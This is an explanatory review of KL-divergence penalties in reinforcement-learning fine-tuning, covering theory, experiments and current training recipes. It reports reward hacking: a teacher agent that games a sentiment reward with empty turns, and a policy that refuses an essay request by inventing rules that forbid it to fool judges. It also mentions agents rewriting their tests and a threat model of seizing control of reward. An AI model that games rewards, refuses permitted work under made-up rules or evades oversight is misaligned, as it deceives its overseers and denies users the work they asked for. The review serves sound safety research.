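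The guarantee concerns average reward, so it does not limit the damage from a single answer. It also covers errors in the reward but not in the reference. Under every altered reward in the set, the reference's answers score at least as high on average as they do under the original reward. So if the reward model overrates the reference's ordinary behaviour, staying close to the reference does not protect against that error.

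## What if the reference model only imitates the people we trust?

The guarantees above compare a policy with its reference, so they offer protection only if the reference is safe. Developers usually trust some group of people rather than a model, but nobody can write down how likely those people are to take each action. Developers therefore train a model to imitate them and use it as the reference. Cohen and colleagues argue that using an imitator can remove this protection, even if the people are perfectly safe and the imitator learns from them as well as possible.

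### Close to the imitator, far from the person

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to an imitator that is close to a trusted person, yet be far from the person. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, while the imitator presses it 1% of the time. The person's divergence from the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, which suggests nearly perfect imitation. A policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes presses the button. Cohen and colleagues show that this can happen however small the first two divergences are.

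The problem comes from the direction of each divergence. Training the imitator minimises the forward KL, KL(person ‖ imitator), which hardly rises if the imitator gives a little probability to things the person never does. The penalty limits KL(policy ‖ imitator), but the policy can still make those actions much more likely. If the imitator presses the button 1% of the time, a policy that always presses it has a divergence of only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

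### How a Bayesian imitator hedges

A Bayesian imitator assigns a prior weight to each of many candidate models of the demonstrator. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes actions, and predicts using the weighted average of the candidates' predictions. If a candidate has weight w, the average gives any sequence of actions at least w times the probability the candidate does. A policy that follows this candidate therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most ln(1/w), however long it continues.

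For example, suppose the correct candidate takes action X 1% of the time and has a weight of 0.999. A wrong candidate always takes X and has a weight of 0.001. The table is for a policy that takes X at every step.

| Step | Imitator's probability of X | KL cost of the step (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 4.51 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.30 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The total approaches ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, and further repetitions add almost nothing, because each X the policy produces shifts the imitator's weights towards the wrong candidate and so raises the probability the imitator assigns to the next X. Measured against the actual demonstrator, every X adds 4.6 nats, and a hundred of them add about 460.

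In this example, the evidence justifies the imitator's uncertainty, but the policy exploits it. By contrast, the robot clones that Rudner and colleagues studied failed because they were too certain in unfamiliar situations.

The size of the problem depends on which wrong candidates the imitator includes and how much weight they get. Cohen and colleagues use a prior that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Its candidates are all the predictors that a computer program can express. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The prior favours simple explanations but never rules out a computable one. Nobody can compute its predictions exactly, so it serves as a mathematical ideal. The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written K, is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

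### The cost of switching to reward-seeking

The theorem concerns one long history in which trusted people choose the first actions and an agent chooses the rest. The agent's utility function U gives each complete history a score between 0 and 1. An event E is any property a history can have, for example that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. An event is unprecedented if it has not happened before.

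Suppose E happens for the first time at time t. Theorem 1 states that for any target v below the highest expected utility still available, some policy achieves more than v at a limited cost. Its KL divergence from the Solomonoff imitator over the rest of the life, even for the worst possible observations, is less than Δ · ln 2 nats, where

Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ).

Here ξ is the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives to the history so far, and d is a constant, roughly the length of code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. The search needs the product v · ξ to recognise a policy that is good enough. Since v is a free choice, one can often pick it to make the product a number with a short description. (The paper prints the bound as Δ / log 2. The last step of its proof gives the form above, which is tighter if the logarithm is natural.)

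The proof builds the policy and then finds it inside the imitator:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with an expected utility above v and follows it.
2. Take any candidate program in the imitator's collection. Make a second version that behaves identically until E happens, then switches to the search program's policy.
3. The second version is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
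4. Before E happens, both versions make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
5. Doing this for every candidate shows that programs which now predict the high-utility policy hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
6. The policy's log-ratio to the imitator is therefore at most Δ · ln 2, as in the example with action X.

The bound does not depend on the demonstrator's character or the length of the agent's remaining life. An agent that need not act urgently can copy the imitator without using any of its KL budget, wait for a simple unprecedented event, and then use the whole budget. If the budget exceeds Δ · ln 2 when the event occurs, the best policy within the budget achieves at least v, because the policy that switches at the event is also within the budget.

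Cohen and colleagues assume that high utility is harmful, based on earlier work arguing that an agent with an imperfect reward could come closest to the maximum by seizing control of the reward and preventing people from interfering. Readers who reject this assumption can still accept the theorem, but it then shows only that the penalty permits near-optimal behaviour.

### Why more data barely helps

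More demonstrations make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but the bound has no term for the amount of data. Data affects the bound only by including more of the simple events, so that the simplest event that has not yet occurred takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in a person's last month with the simplest new event in their second month of life.

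They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the arrival of a particular time step as the event. Some very large numbers have very short descriptions, so there is always a future time step whose number a short program can output.

Such a step need not be far off, because there is a power of two between any step t and step 2t, and describing 2ⁿ takes roughly log₂ n bits plus some overhead. After a billion steps, n is about 30, which takes about 5 bits, and after a billion billion steps, n is about 60, which takes about 6. Squaring the number of steps therefore adds about one bit to this estimate and about 0.7 nats to the safe KL budget.

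A new time step is only trivially novel, and a learned model might ignore it. Self-driving cars are a more practical example, since they keep encountering new road conditions even after their developers have collected enormous datasets.

### The silent teacher

To look for the effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available base model then close to the state of the art, played the student and also served as the teacher's reference policy. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, and the agent received that score, scaled between 0 and 1, as its reward. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

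The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not tune it. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning. They therefore built a cap on KL divergence into the policy. At each token, the network sets how much of the remaining KL budget to use, and the program mixes the agent's proposed distribution with Mixtral's in the proportion that gives that divergence. The total budget rose gradually from zero to 10 or 20 nats per episode during the first half of training.

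The agents learned to leave the teacher's turns empty. The student then tended to answer with an empty turn too, which the classifier rated as neutral and rewarded with 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so many of these rewards fit into one episode. The 20-nat agent used much of its KL budget on the first few empty turns, after which Mixtral predicted more of them and each one added little KL divergence. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns, which again used budget only once. The 10-nat agent's budget was too small for the spacing change, and it produced the empty turns only some of the time.

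The researchers then trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty turns remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, although the lower average might suggest that the agents would behave more like Mixtral. Once an agent has used the divergence needed to make the switch, a longer conversation only gives it more time to benefit, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

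GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the less heavily optimised teacher in each pair.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend 2 to 5 points either way, but they are a poor guide to how much the results would vary between training runs. The researchers did three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four as insufficiently optimised because its agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others. That reason is relevant to a claim about strong optimisers, but the discarded run still shows that training does not always find the exploit.

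### Which steps the experiment tests

Cohen and colleagues divide their argument into four claims. The first is that an imitator must give some probability to actions its demonstrator would never take, and the second is that reinforcement learning can exploit that probability. The third is that policies with near-maximal reward are simple to describe, and the fourth is that imitators are especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour in new situations. They think the experiment supports every claim except the third, because the simplicity of silence is unrelated to its being the best way to earn this reward.

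The support for the first claim is indirect. By the earlier formula, an agent that always does what a reference does once in 22,000 attempts has a KL divergence of at least about 10 nats from that reference. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. They conclude that the agent was more than 10 nats from the people who produced the training data, though at most 10 from Mixtral.

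That is a guess about web text, which also contains damaged transcripts and blank templates. The calculation assumes an agent that is always silent. If an agent were silent in only half its episodes, the event bound would imply a divergence above 10 nats only if fewer than about one in two billion human conversations contained such silence.

The experiment also had no unprecedented event to trigger the switch, so it did not test the role of novelty. A flawed reward would cause trouble even with a perfect imitator if real teachers are occasionally silent. To separate the imitator's errors from the reward's, researchers would need a demonstrator whose true probabilities they know. The clearest finding is the narrower one that, with a real language model as the reference, a policy can incur most of the KL divergence when it starts a strange but simple pattern and add little by continuing it.

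### From the ideal predictor to real models

Solomonoff's predictor has unlimited computing power, and no language model comes close. Cohen and colleagues reply that this predictor represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about increasingly capable predictors. They cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate Solomonoff's preference for short programs. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites several more recent studies of this simplicity bias. But the proof needs more than a general preference for simple functions. It requires the imitator to keep a definite share of its weight on every program that switches behaviour after an event.

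After the switch, the KL penalty stays low only if the imitator also has enough computing power to predict what the reward-seeking policy will do next. The ideal imitator can predict this because it contains a program that runs the same search. A real base model may be unable to anticipate a clever plan. If it gives each of the plan's actions a probability of 10%, every action adds 2.3 nats to the penalty, and a hundred add 230. Silence avoided this increase because it is easy to predict. The penalty may therefore restrain a policy that plans much better than its reference, at least until base models become good at predicting skilled planners.

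The size of the budget also matters. Twenty nats is about 29 bits, or less than four characters of program text at eight bits each. A search program of 200 characters would take 1,600 bits, which gives a bound of about 1,100 nats. Theorem 1 thus gives no reason to expect elaborate reward-seeking under the budgets in the experiment. But the budget in the theorem covers the agent's whole life. At 0.01 nats per token, an agent that runs for a million tokens has 10,000 nats, enough for a program of about 1,800 characters. The result therefore matters more for long-running agents than for a chatbot whose budget and context reset with each short answer.

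Commenters in an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. One suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, so that both a conversation's individual tokens and a high-level summary of it must look normal. With a single imitator this adds no information, because summarising text, like sorting answers into groups, cannot raise the measured divergence. A separate model trained on summaries might help if it gave a silent teacher a much lower probability than the token-level model does.

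### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action. It ranks its candidate models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining candidate assigns to it. If the candidates disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

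In the earlier example, an α of 0.0005 keeps both candidates. The imitator gives each action the lower of the two candidates' probabilities, so X gets the lower of 1% and 100%, and everything else gets the lower of 99% and zero. It therefore takes X 1% of the time and asks for help the other 99%. As soon as the demonstrator does something other than X, the candidate that always takes X is ruled out and the imitator stops asking for help. With an α of 0.01, the imitator would have ignored the wrong candidate from the start.

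If the true demonstrator is among the remaining candidates, the lowest probability they assign to an action is never higher than the demonstrator's own. A policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so any budget is at least as strict as it would be with the demonstrator as the reference. No policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can take an action that the demonstrator never takes. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true demonstrator's model, then with probability at least 1 − δ that model always remains among the candidates.

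An imitator that always asked for help would be safe but useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the probability of asking at each step is cubed and the cubes are added up over all time, the expected sum is finite, so requests become rare even if they never stop. In a toy test, an imitator with about half a million candidate models learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or for about 4% of its recommendations, and no client ever left. This is far better than the theorem guarantees, since with equal prior weights and the test's α of 10⁻¹⁴, the upper limit on the expected sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

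The guarantee requires the demonstrator to match one of the candidates exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many real settings. Choosing α also requires an estimate of the true model's prior weight, and they have no general method for making one. Cohen and colleagues could not test the full design because nobody can run it on a model the size of Mixtral. They hesitate to endorse using a handful of separately trained networks in place of the candidates where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility.

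They also concede that staying close to human behaviour limits what a superhuman system can achieve. A commenter in the online discussion objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Another, replying to a related point, said that people can judge results they could not have produced themselves. People might rightly reward a cure for malaria that involved steps they would never have taken. A penalty for departing from human actions would discourage those steps along with the dangerous ones.

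### Later versions

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) develops a more practical method related to the pessimistic imitator. The method takes several generative models, some of which may be unsafe, and samples an answer only when enough of them agree, abstaining otherwise. The paper measures the overlap between the safe models by adding up the lowest probability that any of them gives to each possible answer. It first considers an idealised method that uses the median of all the models' probabilities. If a majority of the models are safe, this idealised method's risk is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by their overlap. For example, if two of three models are safe, each with a one-in-a-million risk, and their overlap is one half, the risk is at most four in a million.

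The paper's main algorithm is efficient and doesn't require a prior over all programs or information about which models are safe or how much they overlap. But it does require models that don't share the same fault, and networks trained on similar text might all give too much probability to a silent teacher.

Ebtekar and Cohen drop the KL penalty and apply Theorem 1's reasoning to the agent's beliefs about reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, a large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from change. When something simple and unprecedented happens, an agent with a Solomonoff prior cannot rule out that the loss will follow, so its predicted value falls. If it falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn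 from them.

If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a constant, the reward-maximising part of the agent never causes event E before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit of complexity in the events to be avoided doubles the required L. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a limit on the expected number of safety takeovers that is proportional to L, so this limit doubles too.

The agent is uncomputable, and the paper reports no experiments with it. The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike, so it cannot produce an achievement that counts as a simple event if no mentor can produce it. It could also build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

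## Does the penalty reduce reward hacking, and is it still used?

In some experiments a KL penalty prevented severe reward hacking, while in others it helped no more than stopping training early would have, or made no visible difference. Many developers who publish their training methods have dropped the penalty, especially where a program can check the answers, and rely instead on limiting how far the policy moves in each update.

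### Overoptimisation curves

To detect reward hacking, researchers need to know the true reward as well as the proxy, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy, by PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

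At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern that Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's gold score to zero. The gold scores then followed two simple curves:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · ln d)

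The constants a and b differ between the two methods. With a larger b, the gold score peaks earlier and falls faster. The peak is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. With made-up constants of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at 20 nats with a gold score of 1.79, then falls to zero at 148 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies and more training data reduced overoptimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

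In the earlier theory, independent, normally distributed errors in the reward let the true reward keep rising with the proxy. The gold score fell, so the proxies' errors did not fit that description. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length and continue to do so beyond the point where it helps.

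Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, but the two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without affecting either score, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. The same KL figure can therefore correspond to different amounts of optimisation under different methods.

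*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Including the reference policy in the loss, as DPO does, therefore does not by itself prevent overoptimisation.

### A penalty that acts like early stopping

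Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without an explicit KL penalty. When they tried penalties of several strengths, stronger ones made training settle at a smaller divergence from the starting policy, but the gold score there was the same as an unpenalised policy's at that divergence. Gao and colleagues describe the effect as "akin to early stopping".

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence. This fits the theory, because the penalty pulls training towards the tilted distribution, which has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence. But the gold score did not rise with the proxy score, so the extra proxy reward came from the proxy's errors.

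A penalty that works like early stopping can still be useful, since it keeps a policy from drifting past the peak in gold score if training runs too long. But without a gold score, developers can't measure where that peak is, so they have to guess the right penalty strength just as they would have to guess when to stop. Gao and colleagues also warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

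New human comparisons address the cause more directly, because they can train the proxy on the answers the policy now gives. If developers divide training into k equal stages and retrain the proxy at each one, and if a and b stay the same and the distances d add up across stages, the final gold score is b · d · ln k higher than without retraining. In the made-up example, four stages would raise the gold score at 20 nats from 1.79 to 4.28. Gao and colleagues derived this formula from their curves but did not test it.

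### Tests with language models as judges

Developers now often use a language model as the judge instead of a reward model that outputs only a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with such judges. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was the gold judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, then used these models as judges to train other language models with GRPO.

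Policies trained with judges that gave a score without first reasoning showed the familiar pattern of reward hacking, in which the training judge's scores rose while the gold judge's scores fell. To test whether a KL penalty would help, the researchers used their largest judge of this kind, with 14 billion parameters, to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five policies showed similar reward hacking.

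These weights may be weaker than they look. For each prompt, GRPO subtracts the average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. A weight of β therefore acts like β times that standard deviation in units of the original score. If the standard deviation is 0.2, a weight of 0.1 acts like 0.02. The formula that Liu, Yu and colleagues give also puts the penalty in the loss, and the earlier comparison of estimators showed that common implementations of this don't compute the intended gradient. The result is good evidence about the penalty as people usually apply it, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from a stronger or more accurate one.

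Judges that reasoned before scoring led to policies that the gold judge rated highly, but not because the answers were better. One policy learned to refuse the request, invent usage rules that forbade it, and add a note saying that the refusal was correct. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits, it replied that the rules prohibited writing text. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained it without a KL penalty and tested the penalty only with the non-reasoning judge, so it is unclear whether a penalty would have prevented this strategy. Gold-judge experiments also cannot detect an exploit that the gold judge itself rewards, as it did here.

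*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for the penalty. It compares the penalty with no regularisation and with gradient regularisation, an alternative explained below. Some tests used a learned reward model on general instructions, and others used grade-school mathematics problems judged by either a rule-based checker or a small language model. The language model could see the correct answer but was easy to fool. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won against reference answers for the instructions, and true accuracy for mathematics.

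| Task and reward | Model size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, checker | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, checker | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
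| Mathematics, model judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, model judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The penalty helped most in the last row. Without it, the larger model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems when trained against the judge. Models trained without the penalty learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The smaller model's true accuracy peaked early and then fell, so stopping training early might have prevented part of the loss.

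In the instruction experiments, Ackermann and colleagues chose when to stop each run by its win rate during training, and the penalised models still beat the unregularised ones at all three model sizes. This is evidence that the penalty does more than stop training early. But the models were small, and GPT-4.1-nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results.

With the rule-based checker, the penalty made no clear difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's accuracy by 8 points. A penalty restricts both harmful and useful changes to the policy, so whether it helps depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward.

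### Resetting the reference

Some developers keep the penalty but replace the reference with a copy of the current policy after a set number of updates. In theory, this is equivalent to weakening the penalty. If training reaches its optimum in each round, each round applies the same tilt again, so two rounds multiply the original probabilities by exp(2r(y)/β) before rescaling. After i rounds, the result is the tilted distribution for the original reference with a penalty strength of β/i.

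Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a smaller β would do just as well. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, again with a gold reward model as the true reward.

| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The figures are win rates against reference summaries. For the smaller Pythia model, resets beat a fixed reference at every penalty strength tested, so the gain must come from the course of training rather than from the optimum. On the general instructions, however, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest model and worse for the other two.

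Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the shape of the reward around the trained policy. A small change to the model's parameters lowers the proxy reward a lot at a sharp peak and only a little at a flat one. If the true reward changes only slightly between similar answers while the proxy changes a lot, the proxy must be wrong about some of them, so sharp peaks are more likely to reflect errors. In one of their runs, the gradient shrank towards the end of each round, and the peak's sharpness and the proxy's error fell with it.

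Gradient regularisation aims for flat peaks directly. It subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the gradient from the objective, so it needs no reference policy. The program estimates the extra term by moving the parameters a small step along the gradient and computing the gradient again. In the researchers' training runs on mathematics problems, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

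The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes that actions are continuous, although tokens are discrete, and that the true reward changes smoothly. The method also gives no protection where the proxy reward is wrong over a wide, flat region. The experiments support it as an alternative to the KL penalty for small models, but they don't show how it performs on large ones.

### Does the penalty limit emergent misalignment?

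Fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others. Betley and colleagues first reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on subtly harmful answers in four areas. This was supervised training, so they added the penalty to the usual next-token loss and computed the penalty on the training examples. The reference was the original, aligned model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions in the area of the training data.

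| Training data | General, no penalty | General, with penalty | Same area, no penalty | Same area, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

Although the researchers computed the penalty only on the narrow training data, it cut misalignment on general questions by more than 90% in every case. It also made incoherent answers much rarer. But it reduced what the model learned from the training data by 31% to 62%. The lesson here was harmful, but a penalty can block harmless lessons in the same way.

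Kaczér and colleagues found that the penalty hurt performance on algebra problems in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division had swapped meanings. Models fine-tuned without it reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the penalised model scored at most 1%. The penalty did not hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the penalised model scored 44.6% and the ordinary one 41.6%.

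Another defence avoided this trade-off by mixing ordinary, harmless examples into the training data, equal to 5% of its size. The researchers chose examples that the aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. This cut general misalignment by 94% on average without weakening what the model learned from the narrow data, but the model gave more incoherent answers than it did with the penalty.

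Most of these figures come from single training runs. The only test with reinforcement learning used ordinary mathematics problems, where a penalty with β = 0.1 lowered final accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%. That test did not measure whether the penalty prevents misalignment that arises from reinforcement learning.

Removing the penalty can also remove the protection. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes a model that learned to misbehave only in the narrow area when trained with KL regularisation, but became broadly misaligned when training continued without it. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a 2026 paper, reports that the broad solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. On this account, the penalty keeps the model from a solution that training otherwise favours, and a developer who drops it for a later stage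 of fine-tuning could lose the benefit.

Early stopping is again an alternative to the penalty. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. When they trained on medical data, early stopping avoided a related problem, a general tendency to say false things, in 67% of cases.

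*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, much of which depended on a difference in length between the good and bad answers. With lengths equalised, models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Tests of a KL penalty could be just as sensitive to details of the data, so the 90% reduction needs confirmation on other datasets.

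### Limits on each update

PPO and GRPO use clipping to restrain the policy, even when the KL penalty is zero. Clipping compares the policy with π_old, the recent version that generated the current batch of answers, rather than with the fixed reference used in the KL penalty. For each token, the algorithms compute the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under π_old. Once this ratio leaves a set range in the direction the update is pushing it, the token stops contributing to the update.

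Liu, Yu and colleagues trained their judges with a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.3. Suppose a token in a good answer has a probability of 1% under π_old. Once training has raised it to 1.3%, the token stops affecting the update. But the next batch comes from the new policy, so the range moves with it, and after ten such rounds the probability can reach 13.8%. A fixed reference model would still give the token 1%, so the KL penalty would have grown throughout.

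The total divergence can therefore grow without limit, even if every update is small. Suppose each update moves the policy 0.0001 nats from the last version, always in the same direction, and the square roots of the divergences add up. A hundred updates then produce a divergence of 1 nat from the starting policy, and a thousand produce 100 nats. Gao and colleagues observed similar growth without an explicit penalty, with the KL divergence rising roughly as the square of the number of updates.

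Even so, limits on each update may have some of the penalty's effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that PPO's limit makes the divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly. The limit also seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why. This supports replacing the penalty with such limits to slow overoptimisation, but not to guarantee anything about rare events, because the earlier bounds depend on the total divergence from a trusted reference.

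Developers who drop the penalty can still measure the total divergence and stop training if it grows too large. Lambert shows a training run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward rose, while the divergence from the original model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this pattern healthy. It also fits the earlier finding that training on a model's own samples tends to keep it fairly close to where it started.

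### Current recipes

The original version of GRPO included a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues write that, by 2025, the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo described training without one so that the policy could move further from the base model. They cite a 2025 report on Moonshot AI's Kimi models as an example of developers keeping the penalty to make training more stable. Lambert writes that Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy, so the two accounts may refer to different models.

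The trend continued in 2026 with agents that use tools. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". He and his colleagues tested a small penalty while developing TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a command-line terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so their final recipe sets β to zero.

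Tool use has also made it more important to keep the model close to the policy that generated its training samples. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and training may update the policy in the meantime. The software that generates the agent's actions can also assign slightly different token probabilities than the software that trains the model. In both cases, the policy being trained differs from the one that produced the samples, which can make training unstable. In TMax, training was stable on tasks with fewer than 5 turns, but instability increased beyond 10. Lambert argues that drift from the policy that generated the samples is now a more pressing problem than drift from the initial model.

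Newer methods therefore refine the limit on each update. Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) replaces the ratio between a token's two probabilities with an estimate of the total variation distance, which for a single token is the difference between them. If a token's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the ratio is 2, far outside the usual range, although the policy has barely changed. If it falls from 80% to 66%, the ratio is 0.825, which is inside the range, although 14 percentage points of probability have moved to other tokens. With a threshold between 0.1 and 14 percentage points, DPPO ignores the first change and catches the second. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use related rules that discard the contributions of tokens whose probabilities differ too much.

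Lambert links the penalty's decline to the spread of verifiable rewards, which he considers much less prone to overoptimisation than learned reward models. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, are less confident. They point out that a verifier usually checks only the final answer, so it can reward a lucky guess or a made-up argument as much as sound reasoning. An agent may even be able to rewrite the tests that determine its reward.

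Ackermann and colleagues found a milder problem when training with a checker. They trained a model on competition mathematics without regularisation. Between the 250th and 1,000th updates, its accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest questions but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. These changes are small, but they show that optimising against a correct checker doesn't always improve every part of a task. The case for dropping the penalty is strongest when the checker covers nearly everything that matters, and weaker for model judges, given the collapse to 1.9% accuracy.

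All these recipes come from developers who publish their methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the full training objectives of their leading models, so outsiders don't know whether they train with a KL penalty, how strong it is, or which reference model it uses. The published recipes show that developers can train capable models without the penalty, but are weak evidence about what closed laboratories do.

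## Is a fine-tuned model still a conditioned predictor of text?

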